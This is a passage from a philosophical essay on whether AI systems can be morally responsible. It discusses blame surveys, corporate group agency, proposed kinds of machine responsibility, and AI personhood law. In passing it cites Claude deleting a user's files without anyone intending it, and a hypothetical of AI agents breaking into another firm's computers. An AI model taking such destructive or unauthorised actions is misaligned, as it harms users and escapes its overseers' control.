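Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* came closer to testing the manipulation analogy, though the manipulation in its stories changes people's circumstances and not their values. In the first study, 78 people read about a government that destroys its country's food supplies. Hungry workers then raid a village across the border, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version the government planned the raid, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. Respondents blamed the workers less when there was a plan, even though the workers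 knew nothing about it. The average blame rating was 4.35 with the plan and 5.32 without it, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

In a second study of 334 people, the government's plan stayed the same, but the workers attacked either the village the government had chosen or a different one. Respondents blamed the workers slightly less, by 0.22 standard deviations, when they attacked the chosen village. Further studies with other stories suggest that respondents blamed the person less when the manipulator intended the act because they agreed more strongly that the manipulator had *made* the person do it. How much they condemned the manipulator did not explain the reduction in blame.

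Ordinary judgment here differs from Fischer's view that a designer's intentions make no difference to whether the designed person is responsible. It is closer to Gudmunsen's condition, under which the psychologists' manipulation excuses Sally but the storm does not excuse Natalie. But the government's plan only reduced how much people blamed the workers, whereas Gudmunsen's condition would remove Sally's responsibility entirely.

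If people judged machines as they judged these workers, the manipulation analogy would give a machine the best excuse when it did exactly what its maker intended. A drone designed to kill civilians would have a better excuse for killing them than Claude had for deleting Baude's files, which nobody at Anthropic intended. But Phillips and Shaw asked only about people who already had values of their own, so their results may not carry over to an agent that got all its values from its makers.

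### Attitudes to older machines

The machines in these surveys include a robot from before 2007, imaginary humanoids, a program that scores defendants and a fictional pilot. None is an agent built on a language model, so the results cannot show whether attitudes have changed since people began letting AI agents work on their files and databases.

People may come to blame machines more or less than they do now. They blame an AI system more if they think it is more cognitively sophisticated, according to Stuart and Kneer's summary of their earlier paper, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. An agent that discusses its mistakes fluently may therefore attract more blame than a robot that spreads fertiliser. But people who work with such agents every day may come to see them as flawed tools, as Lemkin saw Replit's.

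### Whether the respondents are right

Surveys can show how people use the concept of responsibility, but not whether they use it correctly. In early modern Europe, many people blamed witches for failed harvests, but their agreement did not make anyone guilty. People who blame a robot because they think it knew about the pollution could be making a similar mistake about the robot.

The same caution applies to researchers who assume that the respondents are wrong. Kneer and Christen describe blame for robots as misplaced, but they base this judgment on what they call a broad philosophical consensus, not on their data. Their results refute the claim that people find machine responsibility absurd. They don't refute Sparrow's main argument, which depends on whether a machine can suffer, not on what most people think.

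Survey answers would matter more if Wallace is right that the facts about responsibility depend partly on our practices. But how people respond when a real AI agent harms them is better evidence of those practices than how they rate an imaginary robot. Giving a rating takes a few seconds and has no consequences for the respondent, whereas holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation, withdrawing trust or accepting an apology.

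Surveys can also help philosophers examine their own intuitions. For example, some readers may agree with Mele that Beth is not autonomous, but only because they think her dean wronged her. A survey could test this by giving other respondents a version in which an illness changes her values. If the judgment disappeared in that version, Mele's story would be weaker evidence that an agent's history matters in its own right.

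## Responsibility in companies and proposed kinds for machines

Companies did not evolve, have no bodies that can feel and had no childhoods, yet people blame them and courts fine them. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. List (2021) recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an inquiry found the ferry company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. After long legal proceedings, nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm, because the law focused on individual guilt and did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent.

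If the company was morally responsible for those deaths, an agent can be responsible without the history that the origin argument requires. Fining companies doesn't prove that they are morally responsible, since a fine may only make carelessness expensive. To prove it, one would have to show that companies have the capacities that make blame fitting.

### When a group can be responsible

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a group is an agent if it has states that work like beliefs and goals, and can use its beliefs to pursue its goals. To be responsible, it must also be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond to that judgment. It needs reasonable access to the relevant information and control over which option it takes. *The collective fallacy* (2013) warns against assuming that any group that can act intentionally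 is a moral agent.

A company can make moral judgments through a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can challenge what it did and expect reasons in reply. Pettit calls this being "conversable", and it is close to answerability.

A company can act on a judgment that none of its members holds, which counts against the objection that only the people inside a company ever judge anything. For example, a ferry company might have a rule to fit a warning light for the bow doors if the danger is serious, the light would work and the company can afford it. Each of three managers doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three are against fitting the light. Yet each condition has two votes out of three, so if the company votes on the conditions separately, it will fit the light. List and Pettit proved that groups often cannot keep their judgments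 consistent if the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question.

List thinks an AI system could meet the same conditions. In his view, brains, electronics and organisations can all support agency, and we can see a company as an AI system that runs on people. Engineers could write moral constraints into a self-driving car or train it on thousands of traffic situations paired with the right responses. Written constraints would be easier to check in advance, but a trained car might come closer to human moral judgment. List does not argue that machines must be responsible because we want someone to blame, since we may also want that after a hurricane.

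### What the human members contribute

List notes that people are parts of a company, whereas the people who build an AI system only influence what it does. A company may be able to respond to moral criticism only because someone who works there understands the criticism. List replies that it doesn't matter how a company manages to respond, as long as it does so as a company. That is a fair reply about companies, but it doesn't show that a system with no people in it could respond too.

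Pekka Mäkelä, who with Raul Hakli argued that engineering undermines a robot's autonomy, thinks that groups are too dependent on their members to be responsible themselves. In *Collective Responsibility*, Mäkelä (2013) grants that some groups act intentionally but argues that it would be unfair to hold them morally responsible in their own right, and suggests a comparison with children. As Hakli and Mäkelä summarise the reasons, the members create a group for their own purpose, which becomes the core of its values. They also choose how it will make decisions, and it can act only through what they knowingly do. In the ferry example, the managers presumably chose to vote point by point because they wanted consistent decisions, so even the judgment that none of them shares is a product of their own design.

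This works well for a small firm whose owners can easily change its rules. It is less convincing for a large company that follows rules written decades ago by people who have since died. Nobody at the ferry company chose sloppiness as its purpose. The members of a large company may control it together, although no member could correct it alone. Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, allow that some groups are "functional" agents, which act without having the kind of mental states their members have.

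Hakli and Mäkelä admit that the argument does not fully apply to robots. A finished robot can act without continuous human control, while a group always remains under its members' control. In this respect a robot could be a better candidate for responsibility than a company, so they turned to the origin of the robot's values instead.

Courtenage also starts from a company's dependence on its members, but he thinks this dependence makes the company responsible. He recognizes that his comparison of design to covert manipulation could also excuse companies, because their founders give them goals and procedures. But the members have free will that the founders did not design. A board that comes to care about the environment, for example, can rewrite the company's policies. The founders' manipulation is therefore only partial, and in Courtenage's view only total manipulation would excuse the company.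 A machine's users and developers also have free will, but they are not parts of the machine. If the machine changes its own code, its original design still determines how it evaluates the change.

Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI agents one at a time, and then its directors. Its policies and conduct might stay the same. Courtenage would have to say that the company stopped being responsible at some point, perhaps when the last director left. List could say that it was still responsible if it could still judge its options and answer for them. Mäkelä would say that the company had never been responsible in its own right.

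Companies therefore count against the claim that a responsible agent must itself have evolved or have a living body, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that at least some of its parts must have evolved or be alive. Language models are an awkward case for the weaker claim because they contain no people, yet much of their information about morality comes from people. Courtenage contrasts a company's members with a machine's users and developers, which leaves out the writers whose work influenced a model without their meaning to design it.

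### Children and partial responsibility

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally right or wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also deserve blame. A child who punches a classmate has done something wrong even if she is too young to be blameworthy. Adults can also do wrong without being to blame, for instance if someone forces them to steal a colleague's dog. Semler infers that some agents may be able to act wrongly without ever being blameworthy. One of her examples is Lennie, the cognitively impaired man in *Of Mice and Men* who kills animals, and eventually a person, without meaning to.

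According to Semler, a deontic agent must be able to act intentionally and have some moral concepts. A responsible agent must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. We call Suzie's punch wrong even when she isn't there to hear us, and we say the same about adults who will never learn better, so teaching her can't be our only reason for calling it wrong.

A critic could also say that Suzie has a small amount of adult responsibility. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas an agent either is or is not the kind whose acts can be wrong. The two ideas do differ, but both can apply to Suzie, because her punch can be wrong and she can be slightly to blame for it. The experiments on guilt and apology suggest that children acquire the relevant capacities over several years, so their responsibility probably grows gradually too.

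A machine with a "different variant" of responsibility might likewise have less of what adults have, or it might be responsible in one sense and not another, as Shoemaker thinks some people with dementia are. Neither possibility would set machines apart from people. The origin argument would require a variant not found in people at all, and a reason to count that variant as responsibility.

### Proposals for machines

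Floridi and Sanders, who compared artificial agents to dogs, require the least of a machine. Courtenage reports that they count an artificial agent as free if it could have acted differently because it interacts with its surroundings, has information, works independently and can change its own rules. They do not require it to have a mind. This is responsibility in name only, because the machine need not deserve correction or be able to answer for what it did.

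Dane Gogoshin's proposal, which Vallor and Vierkant reject, starts from how blame affects people. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin 2021) describes a man who has promised to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts, and the man may keep his promises in future to avoid feeling that again. But the resentment does not teach him that breaking promises is wrong, since he already knew that. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame directly shape only behaviour, by making people who are sensitive to them want to follow the rules. On this view, being morally responsible requires only the capacity to meet society's moral demands reliably, and a robot could have this capacity without being hurt by blame.

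This underestimates how much we care about reasons. If the man had stayed at the bar to give first aid to a stranger, he would have broken the same promise, but his friend would probably stop resenting him after learning why. The friend can learn the reason only from what people say and do, as Gogoshin would point out, but the reason would still be what ended the resentment. Resentment can also make someone think about something they had ignored, such as the friend struggling alone with a sofa.

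Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame simply for what they have done, and doubts that blaming people on this basis does much good. The proposal aims at behavioural responsibility, which Gogoshin distinguishes from full moral autonomy.

Daniel Tigard applies Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility to machines. As Gogoshin explains this approach, a machine that had only the feature required for one sense could be responsible in that sense alone. For example, a pharmacy's AI system might be answerable for refusing to falsify the dates on insulin even if it had no regard for the patients.

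The table compares these proposals with Semler's two types of agent and List's conditions.

| Proposal | What the machine needs | What it would have | Function compared with human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interaction, information, independence and changeable rules | None of Shoemaker's three senses, though people may correct it | Same in name only |
| Gogoshin | Reliable conduct by society's moral rules | A limited accountability, without deserved blame | Shares the function of keeping conduct within the rules |
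| Tigard | Character, evaluative judgment or regard for others | Attributability, answerability or accountability, to match | Same functional kind, possibly only in part |
| Semler, deontic agent | Intentional action and moral concepts | Acts that can be wrong, and perhaps attributability or answerability | Same functional kind as a young child's moral agency |
| Semler, responsible agent | Also responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding | Accountability | Same functional kind as an adult's |
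| List | Moral judgment, knowledge and control | Answerability, and fitness to be held responsible | Same functional kind |

Whether a machine's responsibility would be related to ours by descent depends less on the proposal than on how people made the machine. A language model that learned about promises and excuses from human writing is related to us through culture, whichever proposal is right. A robot with a few familiar rules written by its engineers is related to us much more distantly. An agent that evolved in Gudmunsen's simulated world might do everything a responsible person does without being related to us at all.

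Descent does not guarantee function either. An ostrich's wings descend from wings used for flight, but an ostrich can't fly. Similarly, a model that had learned to write apologies without learning to respond to the reasons behind them would not be responsible, even though it would be related to responsible beings.

In her thesis, Semler argues that the AI systems of early 2025 lacked the mental states needed for intentional action, so they were not even deontic agents. Chai and Railton's account requires less for agency. Semler also argues that a machine without consciousness could be a fully responsible moral agent and still be unsuited to some roles in the moral community. On this view, people can doubt that a machine could be a good friend or judge without denying that it is responsible.

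### Whether makers could hide behind their machines

If a machine can be responsible, its maker may try to shift the blame onto it. List is concerned that companies could hand risky decisions to AI systems and then excuse themselves because "the algorithm did it". Even giving machines a weaker kind of responsibility might help companies do this, since a jury could easily take "accountable" in Floridi and Sanders's sense to mean fully responsible.

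A common reply is that blaming one agent does not reduce the blame others can bear. Two burglars who rob a house together can both be fully guilty. *Robot Criminals* argues that criminal liability for robots would not remove the liability of manufacturers, trainers and owners, and could even help identify the people at fault. List holds that people can still be responsible for their part in operating, authorising or designing a system.

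This is right in principle, but Kneer and Christen's survey suggests people may not reason this way. Their respondents seemed to shift responsibility from the robot pilot to the general. If people came to blame robots as much as human pilots, they might blame generals less.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks we should see most such machines as working under human supervision. He holds that a machine would have to understand criticism of its conduct, and either defend or change what it does, to be a responsible agent even within a limited area. The cars he discusses pursue goals that people set, and people can stop them or update their software. Unpredictability alone does not excuse those people, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does.

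Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016. After one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, the company admitted that it bore "some responsibility". After a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Tesla could shift the blame to the customer without treating the car as responsible.

Semler's distinction allows for a different problem, a wrong for which nobody is to blame. A machine that could act wrongly but not deserve blame might harm someone even though its makers and users had taken every reasonable care. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI creates such a gap. Even if it does create one, the gap is not entirely new, since a small child can hurt someone despite having careful parents. We may still expect the family to pay for a window the child breaks, but we don't treat the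 child as an adult.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on the responsibility, with money or insurance to back it. A machine with no assets cannot pay compensation, so a company that named one as the responsible party would protect itself much as it might by using an empty subsidiary. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking its quality. It adds that people can plausibly transfer responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

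### The law in late 2026

In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

Some American states have also moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho ruled it out in 2022, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising it in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, also declared AI systems nonsentient and made the people and companies behind them responsible for the harm they cause. These measures provide little evidence about whether a machine could be morally responsible. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment, so it is a decision about legal status rather than a finding about what AI can do.

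California has dealt more directly with the worry that people will blame machines to avoid responsibility. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers during a test, and the state sued the company for inadequate safeguards, the claim would concern what the company should have foreseen and prevented. The state could therefore win whether or not the agents were responsible for anything.

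List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that group responsibility supports both civil and criminal liability for companies. Lawmakers have changed their minds about such artificial agents before. Twenty years after the ferry disaster, Britain made it easier to convict companies of manslaughter. Prosecutors no longer have to find one senior person who embodied the company and was personally guilty. They can rely on gross failures in how the company organised its work.
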